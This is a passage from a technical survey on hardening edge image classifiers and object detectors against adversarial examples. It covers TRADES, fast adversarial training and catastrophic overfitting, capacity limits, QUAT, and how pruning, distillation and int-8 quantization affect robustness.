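The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images, and is large when a small change to the image alters the answer. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Because the second term doesn't use the label, unlabeled images can contribute to it. The attack has to start slightly away from the clean image, since the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero.

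Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 1 point and reduces clean accuracy by 2. A sensible way to choose the weight is to set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy for the product, then take the largest weight that meets it.

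The robust accuracy figures somewhat overstate robustness, because PGD is not the strongest attack available. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports a TRADES ResNet-18 with 82.4% clean accuracy, 52.7% under 20-step PGD and 49.6% under AutoAttack.

### Cheaper training

Attack steps take up most of the computation in adversarial training, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use fewer of them. Single-step training uses FGSM, often from a random starting point, and needs two forward-backward passes per batch.

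"Free" adversarial training reduces computation in another way, by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. After computing the gradient for the weights, the pass continues one layer further to compute the gradient for the pixels, which adds almost no computation. Free training repeats this several times on each batch and cuts the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

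*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares about twenty such methods on ResNet-18 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as plain PGD training. Single-step training with a random start averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of over 5 points between runs. The better recent single-step methods reached about 50%.

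PGD training also reached 50.5% once it kept a running average of the weights. After each update, the averaged weights w̄ move a little towards the current weights w, for instance by

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Averaging is an easy choice because it gains 6 points for little work and leaves the network on the device the same size. However, many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using stored statistics. Pan found that an averaged network with outdated statistics did no better than chance, and he recomputed them from 4,096 training images before evaluating the network.

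### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero while it still resists the single-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues encountered this in 2017. Their smaller CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM images, scored 87.4% on clean images, 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images should always raise suspicion.

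Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and tracked the collapse, which came around the 20th of 100 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on held-out images under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and finer measurements showed that most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Someone who logged only the training loss, clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would therefore think the model was improving.

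The log has to include a multi-step attack, run on perhaps 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. Pan counts a collapse when three things happen together:

- Accuracy under 10-step PGD falls by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10% for the next three epochs.
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

A 3-step PGD attack is too weak to detect the collapse in robustness. The model's measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86% during the collapse because the model had started to mask its gradients. A slow decline in robustness over many epochs is a different problem, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) calls robust overfitting.

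Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that a fixed step size largely causes the collapse. FGSM always moves each value by the same amount, so the model can learn to resist changes of that size without resisting smaller ones. One of their collapsed models, trained at 8/255, did well under FGSM at 6/255 and badly at 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early symptom, in which the attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger, with the training perturbation as the trigger.

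Pan's explanation concerns the weights. As he moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Training therefore has almost no signal to push the weights back. These explanations are compatible, since a fixed attack could be why the training loss is so uninformative.

Warning signs appear only shortly before robust accuracy falls. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start and end of the attack, both of which single-step training already computes. In their CIFAR-10 run, the gradients stopped pointing the same way at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their method, SORA, uses this comparison to shorten the attack step when the loss surface becomes too curved.

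Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with this rule, compared with two of four without it. The method is sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a limit of 8 points led to 50.6% final robust accuracy, while a limit of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later and led to 7.9%. The reset also failed for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted along with the weights.

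Methods that are safe on CIFAR-10 may fail on a product's own data. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue. Two established single-step methods had less than 2% robust accuracy, while SORA had 35.5%. Tuning the older methods didn't produce settings that worked on both datasets.

For a small model, single-step training may not save enough time to justify this trouble. One of Pan's ResNet-18 runs took about two hours with PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours with the fastest competitive methods, and most edge models are smaller than ResNet-18. For those models, the multi-step attack is probably the better choice, with single-step methods kept for very large datasets or long searches over settings.

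### Why small models pay more

Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The wide one had ten times as many filters in most layers, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights.

| Training | Narrow: clean | Narrow: PGD | Wide: clean | Wide: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| On PGD images | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The narrow and wide networks ended up almost equally robust, but the narrow one lost 13.3 points of accuracy on unaltered images and the wide one lost 7.9. Users would notice this loss on a device that mostly processes unaltered images, because it would misclassify nearly three times as many of them as before.

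The narrow network seems to have done poorly because it couldn't fit even the images it was training on. Its training loss on PGD images stayed at 1.11, while the wide network's fell to 0.02. More training data would probably do little for a network in this state.

Even smaller networks fail completely and give every image the same label. This is easy to spot in the training log because the loss stays near ln 10, or 2.3, with ten equally common classes, and near 0.69 with two. A smaller ε, or one that grows gradually during training, is worth trying before giving up on the architecture. *ProARD* (2025) also describes adversarial training as less effective in lightweight networks, and uses distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one.

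RobustBench shows the method's progress on larger models. The table lists some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 as of April 2026. The weight counts are those of the standard architectures.

| Network | Weights | Added synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
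| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 100 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | none | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | none | 78.9% | 35.0% |

The three networks trained on 100 million synthetic images (images made by a generative model) used the same training method, so they give the cleanest comparison of size. The network with 11 million weights had 7.6 points lower robust accuracy than the one with 267 million. In a similar series trained on 1 million synthetic images, the gap was 7.5 points. The ResNet-20 result is harder to interpret because it dates from 2019, and later training methods might improve it.

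ResNet-20 is the only one of these networks that would fit comfortably on an ordinary microcontroller. At 8 bits per weight it takes about 0.27 MB, while ResNet-18 takes 11 MB, far more than the working memory of even the STM32N6. The ranking also contains no MobileNets, the compact networks that phones commonly run. A developer with a MobileNet or a microcontroller model therefore has no publicly ranked result to aim for, and can expect results well below the top of the table.

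More classes also make the task harder. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's ranking is 42.7%. Pan's best ResNet-18 reached 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

All of these figures are for white-box attacks. Hardened models do much better against transfer attacks, at least when the adversarial images are made on ordinary models. Mądry and colleagues' wide network kept 86.0% accuracy on PGD images made on an undefended version of itself, barely below its clean accuracy, but only 64.2% on images made on another adversarially trained copy.

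Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their large TRADES model scored 87.6% on adversarial images made on an ordinary network and 70.1% on those made on a robust one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines how adversarial images made on robust models transfer better, using free adversarial training on 36 architectures, including MobileNets. A transfer test against a hardened edge model should therefore use images made on another hardened model, or it will greatly overstate robustness.

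### Choosing the budget and the attack

The ε for training should come from the threat model. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) found that a CIFAR-10 model was most robust at a given ε when trained with that ε. A developer who is unsure of the right value has to train several models. Trying four values with seven attack steps takes about 32 times the compute of one ordinary run.

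Training at a larger ε than necessary lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and training at a smaller one leaves the model vulnerable to larger perturbations. How quickly accuracy falls past the training ε depends on the task. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost accuracy smoothly as perturbations grew past that limit. Their handwritten-digit model lost accuracy steeply just past its training ε of 0.3, possibly because its first layer had learned thresholds tuned to exactly that value.

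Seven to ten PGD steps of about a quarter of ε each are a reasonable initial setting for the training attack. Seven steps of 2 levels add up to 14, almost the full width of the allowed range from −8 to +8, so the attack can reach most of that range from any starting point. Testing needs more steps and other attacks, because *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on one attack's images can overfit to that type of attack.

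The choice of norm also matters. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit model against L∞ changes, then attacked it with L2 changes. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even with large changes, but an attack that used only the model's output labels showed that the model was much more fragile than the PGD results suggested. It still withstood L2 attacks better than an ordinary model.

### QUAT: hardened object detectors on a Jetson

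Most devices with a camera need to locate objects as well as name them. In *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (2022), Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tried adversarial training on object detectors. Their method, Quartet Adversarial Training (QUAT), is named after the four kinds of attack it uses. These make the detector miss objects, mislabel them, detect objects that aren't there, or make errors of any kind.

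The first version divided the training photographs into four parts, applied a different attack to each, and added the successfully attacked images to the clean set. This enlarged the set from 16,551 images to about 27,000 and lengthened training. For each photograph, the second version randomly loaded either the clean image or an attacked copy. The copies came from four attacks, three budgets (8, 16 and 32 out of 255) and three different detectors. This version fine-tuned detectors for 15 to 25 rounds, whereas ordinary training usually takes more than 100.

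Both versions generated the attacked images before training began. This takes much less computation than running PGD on every batch, but it loses the central feature of the min-max objective, because the attacks are never updated as the model's weights change.

Canady and colleagues trained everything on a desktop computer with an 8 GB graphics card, then tested the detectors there and on a Jetson TX2, an embedded GPU. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rises as a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

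| Detector | Clean mAP | Largest gains on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20–25% | 1–2 points |
| YOLOv3 | about 45% | 17 points (first version), over 25 (second) |
| Faster R-CNN | 60–70% | about 10–15 points (second version) |

The first version lowered mAP on clean images by 1 to 3 points. With the second, Faster R-CNN did as well as before on clean images or slightly better, which is unusual for adversarial training. Scores on the Jetson matched those on the desktop, but inference took 50 to 350 ms per image on the Jetson, compared with roughly 10 to 80 ms on the desktop. Hardening slightly changed the timing of some detectors, likely because a detector's running time depends partly on how many objects it finds.

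YOLOv3-tiny, the detector that matters most for small devices, gained the least. Canady and colleagues suggest that it has too few weights to benefit from the extra data. That fits the capacity experiments, but the team reports training it for only 100 to 200 iterations, compared with 50,000 for the full YOLOv3, so the smaller gain may be due to its size, insufficient training, or both.

A larger limitation is that all of the gains were measured against transfer attacks. Every detector faced the same 36 sets of attacked test images, which came from attacks on three standard detectors. An attacker with the hardened detector's weights would compute new images for it, and would very likely do much better.

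### Perturbations absent from training

Canady and colleagues also tested their detectors on an attack they had not trained on, Poltergeist, a physical attack that aims sound at a camera's motion sensors so that its image stabilization blurs the picture. The simulated blur cut YOLOv3-tiny to 0% mAP, hardened or not. The best result for the hardened YOLOv3 was 28.6%, twice that of the ordinary version but still poor. The hardened Faster R-CNN detectors averaged 6–8%, at most about 2 points better than the ordinary ones.

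A budget of 8/255 excludes stickers and blur, which changes many pixels by large, coordinated amounts. A developer whose threat model includes either has to add it to the training attack. For a sticker, this means choosing a region of the image and running PGD only on the pixels in that region, with no limit on how much they can change. *KDAT* tunes object detectors on images with adversarial patches without adding to their inference time.

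Training against two kinds of attack roughly doubles the computation needed to generate attacks. With seven steps for noise and seven for patches, a batch needs 14 attack passes and at least one more to update the weights. The model also has to fit both kinds of altered image, and a small network may not have enough capacity.

### Training on the device

Adversarial training normally happens on a workstation or server, and only the finished model goes to the device. Canady (2024) writes in *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Approaches for Edge-based Applications* that defenses against adversarial attacks require too much computation to run at the edge.

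The arithmetic for a microcontroller supports this. A forward and backward pass together take about three times as long as a forward pass alone. On the slowest board that Huckelberry and colleagues timed, with 245 ms per query, one CIFAR-10 image would need

0.245 s × 3 × 8 ≈ 5.9 s

for seven attack steps and an update. One epoch of 50,000 images would take 3.4 days, and a hundred epochs would take eleven months. Memory is a further obstacle. During inference a chip can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but a backward pass needs most of those outputs again. Training also normally needs finer arithmetic than 8-bit integers provide.

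Phones and embedded GPUs could manage short fine-tuning runs. QUAT's second version suggests having a server prepare the attacked images so that the device only trains on them. Each image then needs one forward-backward pass instead of eight, but the attacks don't adapt to the model.

Federated learning is the usual way to train on many devices without collecting their data. Each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own images and sends back only the changed weights, which a server averages. In federated adversarial training, each device also attacks its own images before every update. This suits private data such as doorbell footage, but the weakest hardware in the system has to handle the eightfold computation, and the server may have to wait for the slowest devices or leave them out. An attacker who owns one of the devices can also send back harmful weight changes. For a microcontroller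 product, the only realistic choice is to train the model centrally and ship the result.

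## Keeping robustness through pruning, distillation and quantization

Many hardened models have to shrink to fit on a device. Pruning removes weights, distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one, and quantization rounds the network's numbers to integers. All three change the function the network computes, so the compressed model may lose the robustness that adversarial training gave the original.

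### When to compress

A developer can harden a large network and then compress it, compress an ordinary network and then fine-tune it on adversarial examples, or simulate the compression during adversarial training.

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) pruned or quantized ordinary and adversarially trained networks, then fine-tuned them on clean or attacked images. Pruning removed 80% of each network's filters, and quantization rounded values to 8-bit integers after training. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout and tested the larger networks (WideResNets and vision transformers) with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on six image datasets.

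In preliminary tests on smaller networks, compression without fine-tuning sharply reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Fine-tuning a compressed robust model on clean images restored its clean accuracy but removed much of its robustness. Fine-tuning on adversarial images raised robust accuracy in every case, and in the larger networks it made compressed models about as robust as uncompressed models adversarially trained from the start.

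Clean fine-tuning is the step most likely to make a developer lose robustness by accident, because compression tools normally fine-tune on clean images. Quantization-aware training also uses clean images unless the developer adds adversarial examples. A team could spend days hardening a model and then lose much of that robustness in a routine last step.

Adversarial fine-tuning also takes little compute. If one ordinary epoch of the full network is one unit of compute, a hundred epochs of adversarial training with seven attack steps take 800 units. A hundred ordinary epochs followed by ten adversarial ones take 180, or about 108 if pruning cuts the network's operations to a tenth before the adversarial epochs.

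It is less clear that this works for microcontroller models. A WideResNet has spare capacity and may still have enough after pruning. The narrow CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained could not fit adversarial versions of its training images even with full adversarial training, and a few epochs of fine-tuning would not have given it more capacity.

### Pruning a robust network

Thorsteinsson and colleagues scored each filter by adding up the absolute values of its weights, then removed the filters with the lowest scores. Removing a filter also removes the part of the next layer that read its output. If pruning removes 80% of the filters in every layer, an inner layer keeps 20% of its inputs and 20% of its outputs, so it keeps only

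0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of its weights. ResNet-18 would shrink from 11 million weights to about 0.45 million, small enough for many microcontrollers at 8 bits each. In practice it would keep somewhat more, because its shortcut connections require some layers to have matching widths.

Pruning can also set individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. This helps less on a small device, because most chips still multiply by the zeros unless special software skips them.

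The size of a filter's weights doesn't measure how much the filter contributes to robustness. A robustness-aware method would instead prune the filters whose removal least increases the error on attacked images. This takes more computation because estimating each filter's effect requires adversarial examples.

The layers also need not shrink equally. In *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, Yadulla, Konda and colleagues attach an extra classifier to each of several layers and compare its class probabilities with the network's final ones. They prune a layer more heavily if the two are close. This tends to spare the early layers, which detect simple features that the later layers depend on. However, the comparison involves no attack, so it measures a layer's contribution to the answer and only indirectly its contribution to robustness. The reported results are hard to rely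 on because the test datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the abstract but Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet in the description of the experiments.

### Distilling a robust teacher

In robust distillation, a large adversarially trained network (the teacher) provides targets for a small one (the student). A typical loss for one image x with label y is

α · CE(S(x), y) + (1 − α) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ))

T and S are the class probabilities from the teacher and the student. CE is the ordinary classification loss, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The attack chooses δ to fool the student, and training then moves the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean image. TRADES has a similar term, but it uses the network's own output on the clean image as the target.

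Suppose the label of an image is "cat", and the teacher gives 60% to cat, 30% to dog and 10% to the other classes. A small student network that can't fit hard labels on attacked images may still fit these probabilities, because they require less certainty than the label does. The student also learns from them which classes are easy to confuse.

The teacher adds computation to training. With seven attack steps, the student needs eight forward-backward passes per image, which take about as long as 24 of its forward passes. If the teacher needs 40 times as many operations per forward pass as the student, running it once per image raises the total from 24 to 64 student forward passes. The developer can avoid most of this extra computation by storing the teacher's outputs after computing them once, but then each image has to stay the same in every epoch, without random crops or flips.

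Yadulla and colleagues discard every training image that the teacher misclassifies even without an attack. If the teacher is 85% accurate on the training set, the student loses 15% of its images, probably the hardest ones. When data is scarce, it seems better to keep those images and train on their true labels.

Costa and Pinto's test of defensive distillation illustrates how much the choice of teacher matters. This older defense uses an ordinary teacher and divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, which was 20 in their test, during training. On CIFAR-10, the int-8 student kept 65.7% accuracy on AutoAttack images generated against its float version, while the undefended model kept 9.8%. On images from the C&W-L∞ attack, the student kept only 5.0%, slightly less than the undefended model's 5.6%, and the average perturbation was the same size.

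The AutoAttack result therefore probably reflects gradient masking. The device doesn't divide the logits by 20, so they are much larger than in training, and the softmax saturates. The gap was even wider on coffee leaves, where accuracy was 91.8% under AutoAttack and 5.0% under C&W-L∞. Distillation from an ordinary teacher can make a small model more accurate, but these results give no reason to expect that it also makes the model robust.

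### How rounding erases or enlarges a change

In the earlier example of 8-bit arithmetic, the layer's outputs run from −1 to 3 in steps of 0.0157, so an output of 0.500 rounds to 0.502. If an attack raises the output from 0.500 to 0.505, it still rounds to 0.502 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 0.510, it rounds to 0.518, and rounding increases the change from 0.010 to about 0.016.

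More generally, let Δ be a change smaller than the step s, and suppose that values fall evenly within their steps. The change then crosses a rounding threshold with probability Δ/s, and becomes s when it does. Its average size stays the same, since (Δ/s) · s = Δ, but its root-mean-square size, which weights large changes more heavily, grows from Δ to

√(Δ · s)

After rounding to 8 bits, a change of 0.010 has a root-mean-square size of 0.0125. With 2 bits, the layer has only four levels, spaced 1.33 apart, and the root-mean-square size is 0.115, more than eleven times the original change. Rounding to 8 bits therefore enlarges typical changes only slightly, while rounding to 2 bits erases most small changes and greatly enlarges the rest.

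In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) attacked ResNet-34 networks at several bit widths on ImageNet. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks were more accurate than the 32-bit one under small perturbations, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the perturbations grew. Gradient masking may explain part of their advantage under small perturbations. Costa and Pinto saw a related effect when they tested int-8 models on PGD images made in floating point. On CIFAR-10 and coffee leaf images, the int-8 models' accuracy dropped in steps as ε increased, while that of the float and int-16 models declined smoothly.

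The layers can enlarge the change further. Let e₀ be the size of the change to the input and eₗ its size after layer l. If a layer stretches any change by at most a factor k, and rounding adds at most r, then

eₗ ≤ k · eₗ₋₁ + r

If a change starts at size 1 and each layer adds a rounding error of up to r = 0.1, the limit after ten layers is 2 when k = 1. When k = 1.3, the limit is about 18, because each layer can multiply both the original change and the earlier rounding errors by 1.3.

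Defensive quantization, which Ji Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to keep k close to 1. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when multiplying by the weights leaves the length of every vector unchanged. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, cannot increase the distance between two inputs either. Shortcut connections need separate treatment because they add a layer's input to its output, which can double a change in that input.

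The penalty takes little computation compared with an attack, and it adds none on the device. But it limits how strongly the network can respond to real differences between images, which may lower the clean accuracy of a small model. Training only encourages a small k, so the finished network comes with no guarantee. It makes sense to use the penalty alongside adversarial training, and to measure k again after the conversion tool has merged batch normalization into the weights, since merging changes the weights.

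### Hardened int-8 models

Costa and Pinto tested how much robustness from adversarial training remains after quantization. They retrained their three float models with PGD and then converted them to integers. Training used a perturbation budget of 0.008, or two intensity levels out of 255, and ten attack steps, each a tenth of that size.

The table gives int-8 accuracy before and after hardening. They made the attacked images on the float version of each model.

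| Task | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack budget | C&W-L∞ | C&W-L∞, average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% → 81.8% | 9.8% → 73.2% | 1 level | 5.6% → 18.0% | 0.26 → 0.66 |
| Person detection | 91.0% → 78.5% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 1 level | 3.3% → 42.6% | 0.81 → 1.76 |
| Coffee leaves | 97.0% → 96.0% | 9.5% → 76.9% | 2.3 levels | 3.3% → 29.5% | 2.42 → 4.61 |

The strong AutoAttack results cover changes of only one level (1/255), which is an eighth of the usual budget and half the budget used in training. C&W-L∞, which has no fixed budget, removed most of the hardened models' robustness. Its largest change to any value averaged about 0.02, or five levels. Hardening did force the attack to make much larger changes, so the models also gained some robustness beyond their training budget. None of these results supports a claim of robustness at 8/255.

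The person detector's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (81.4%) than on clean images (78.5%), probably because the two tests used different samples of images. This is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

Nearly all of the lost clean accuracy came from adversarial training. Quantizing the hardened models lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on person detection, and raised it slightly on coffee leaves. The loss from adversarial training varied much more. The person detector's error rate on clean images more than doubled, from 9% to 21.5%, while the coffee model lost one point of accuracy. Developers can't predict this loss from published CIFAR-10 results and have to measure it on their product's own data.

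Costa and Pinto's results are consistent with their conclusion that a defense which protects a float model also protects its integer versions, but the evidence is incomplete. The hardened CIFAR-10 model scored 69.3% in floating point and 73.2% in int-8 on the same images, which AutoAttack had generated against the float version. An attack on a simulated int-8 model, using straight-through gradients, might well have lowered the int-8 score.

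Hardening made the CIFAR-10 model harder to fool, but the accuracy of its int-8 version fell from 78.4% to 43.4% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the float model. The average L2 change needed to fool the float model grew from 0.08 to 0.42, or about two intensity levels per color value. Rounding erases few changes of that size, so more of the images that fooled the float model also fooled the int-8 version.

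Ensemble adversarial training performed badly. It adds adversarial images generated against other models to the training data, which takes less computation because it requires less thorough attacks on the model being trained. With this method, the int-8 person detector lost 16 points of clean accuracy, yet scored only 2.3% under AutoAttack and 0.5% under C&W-L∞. On CIFAR-10, the int-8 model kept 83.5% under the label-only Boundary Attack but only 4.0% under C&W-L∞, so testing with the Boundary Attack alone would have made a nearly unprotected model look robust.

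Sinkhorn adversarial training is a variant that also reduces the distance between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images. It scored within about 5 points of plain PGD training on both attacks. Plain PGD training is simpler and did at least as well in five of the six comparisons.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the input

Jacobian regularization tries to make a network robust without generating attacks. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value, with 10 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Training adds the sum of their squares to the loss:

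L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²

Suppose the highest logit leads the next by a margin m. For small changes, where the network behaves almost linearly, the L2 change needed to close that lead is at least

m / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖)

With a margin of 3 and a Jacobian norm of 4, the estimated distance is 0.53, just above the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Halving the norm would double the distance. But the estimate uses the derivatives at a single point, and an attacker can search for nearby points where the network is more sensitive. Computing the norm exactly also takes one backward pass per class, so with ten classes the penalty may take more compute than seven steps of PGD.

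*Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model with a 410 KB memory footprint. It uses stochastic ternary quantization, in which weights end up with one of three values. Early in training, the method quantizes only some of the weights, favoring those that rounding changes least, and the share grows until it can cover the whole network.

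Their model was on average more accurate than the comparison models under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 images and black-box attacks on spoken commands. An earlier version averaged 8.3% higher accuracy than the MLPerf Tiny reference on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% higher on spoken commands. Gains over undefended models are weak evidence of how the method compares with adversarial training. Very coarse rounding weakens query attacks, so part of the black-box gain may be gradient masking.

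Their theoretical explanation is also weak. They argue that QKeras, the library they used for quantization-aware training, regularizes the Jacobian because it passes each layer's derivatives backward during training. But all neural networks trained by backpropagation do this, including those that FGSM fools easily. Computing a derivative doesn't make it smaller unless the loss contains a term that penalizes its size. In a quantized network, such a term would also have to use approximate derivatives.

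Zakariyya and colleagues consider white-box attacks less interesting because most companies don't publish the models in their products, but that reasoning fails for a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

### Patches and changing bit widths

Rounding offers little protection against patches, which change pixels by far more than a rounding step. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on 32-bit CIFAR-10 networks and tested them at lower precision. An 8 by 8 pixel patch, covering 6% of the image, succeeded 88% of the time on a full-precision network, 85% after post-training quantization and 82% with quantization-aware training.

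Their defense, QADT-R, trains on images with patches and has three parts:

- It rounds both the patch and the image at the simulated bit width before training on them, so that the patches work in quantized networks.
- At each training step, it picks a random precision for the network, from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits.
- It adds noise to the gradients during training, with the aim of making patches harder to optimize.

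The baseline was ordinary patch-based adversarial training. The tests used a ResNet with under a million weights on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 with about 22 million on ImageNet. The table gives the 8-bit results against LAVAN, an attack that optimizes a visible patch. A lower attack success rate is better, and "new patches" differ from the training patches in structure, scale or quantization.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success, new patches |
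|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch training | 84.6% | 46.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, QADT-R | 84.3% | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, patch training | 80.9% | 47.2% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, QADT-R | 81.3% | 28.4% | 31.6% |

Ordinary patch training lost most of its benefit on new patches, which is a warning against training on only one kind of patch. QADT-R apparently avoided this problem with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points below the 87.8% of an undefended 8-bit CIFAR-10 model.

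There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the attack success rate against QADT-R falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in the experiment that removes one part of the defense at a time, the rate against the complete version rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. The ImageNet accuracy is also surprisingly high, since ResNet-34 normally reaches about 73%.

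None of the attacks in the main results was designed specifically against QADT-R. An attacker who has the finished weights can compute clean gradients from them, so noise in the training gradients is no obstacle. Removing this part of the defense raised the 8-bit attack success rate by only 2.9 points, while removing the quantized patches raised it by 10.3 points. A developer who ships a single int-8 model could therefore start with varied patches and simulated 8-bit rounding, and add random bit widths only if they help against an adaptive attack.

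Guesmi and colleagues also compared rounding after PGD training with simulating the rounding during it (quantization-aware training). Clean accuracy was 78.3% for the hardened float model, 71.8% with quantization-aware training and 65.3% with rounding afterwards. Quantization-aware training also did better under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03, with 68.6% accuracy against 62.9%. But an undefended quantization-aware model scored 52.6% in the same test, which strongly suggests gradient masking. The comparison is a reason to try quantization-aware adversarial training when rounding afterwards does visible damage, although rounding did almost none in Costa and Pinto's int-8 models.

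### A working order

For most edge models it makes sense to start with the cheapest option and continue only if the result falls short.

1. **Harden a network that already fits the device.** Use PGD training or TRADES with averaged weights, and record clean and robust accuracy. Every compressed model has to beat this baseline at the same size and speed.
2. **If the baseline is too weak, start from something larger.** Harden a large network and use it as a teacher for the small one, or prune it. Before going on, attack the large network thoroughly, because a teacher that only masks its gradients has no robustness to pass on.
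3. **Prune in stages, with adversarial fine-tuning after each.** Measure robust accuracy after the fine-tuning, using new attacks on the pruned network. Stop when another stage costs more accuracy than the product can afford.
4. **Merge batch normalization into the weights and round to int-8.** Compare the float model with a simulated int-8 version under separate attacks on each. If clean accuracy falls sharply, check the calibration data before changing the training.
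5. **If rounding costs too much robustness, fine-tune with the rounding simulated.** Both the attack and the weight update should run through the simulated int-8 network. Watch for signs of masking, since a training attack with poor gradients produces weak adversarial examples.
6. **Test the integer file that will ship.** Repeat the tests of the undefended model, with new images made on the hardened versions. Huckelberry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 copy by fine-tuning a ready-made ResNet-50 for only ten epochs, so an attack through a copy is affordable too.

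The comparison in step 4 is more sensitive if the developer tests both versions on the same images and counts the images whose outcome differs. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 images withstand every attack in floating point but not in int-8, and 10 do the reverse. The net loss is 30 images, or 3 points. Chance would typically produce a difference of about √50, or 7 images, so the loss is almost certainly real. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each version, a 3-point difference could easily arise by chance.

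## Proving robustness of integer networks with interval bounds

Even when every attack in a test fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed. A deterministic certificate rules this out by proving that one particular network gives the same answer for every input within ε of that image.

For an image x with label y, the quantity to compute is the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class c:

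m = min [ f(x′)_y − f(x′)_c ] over all c ≠ y and all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

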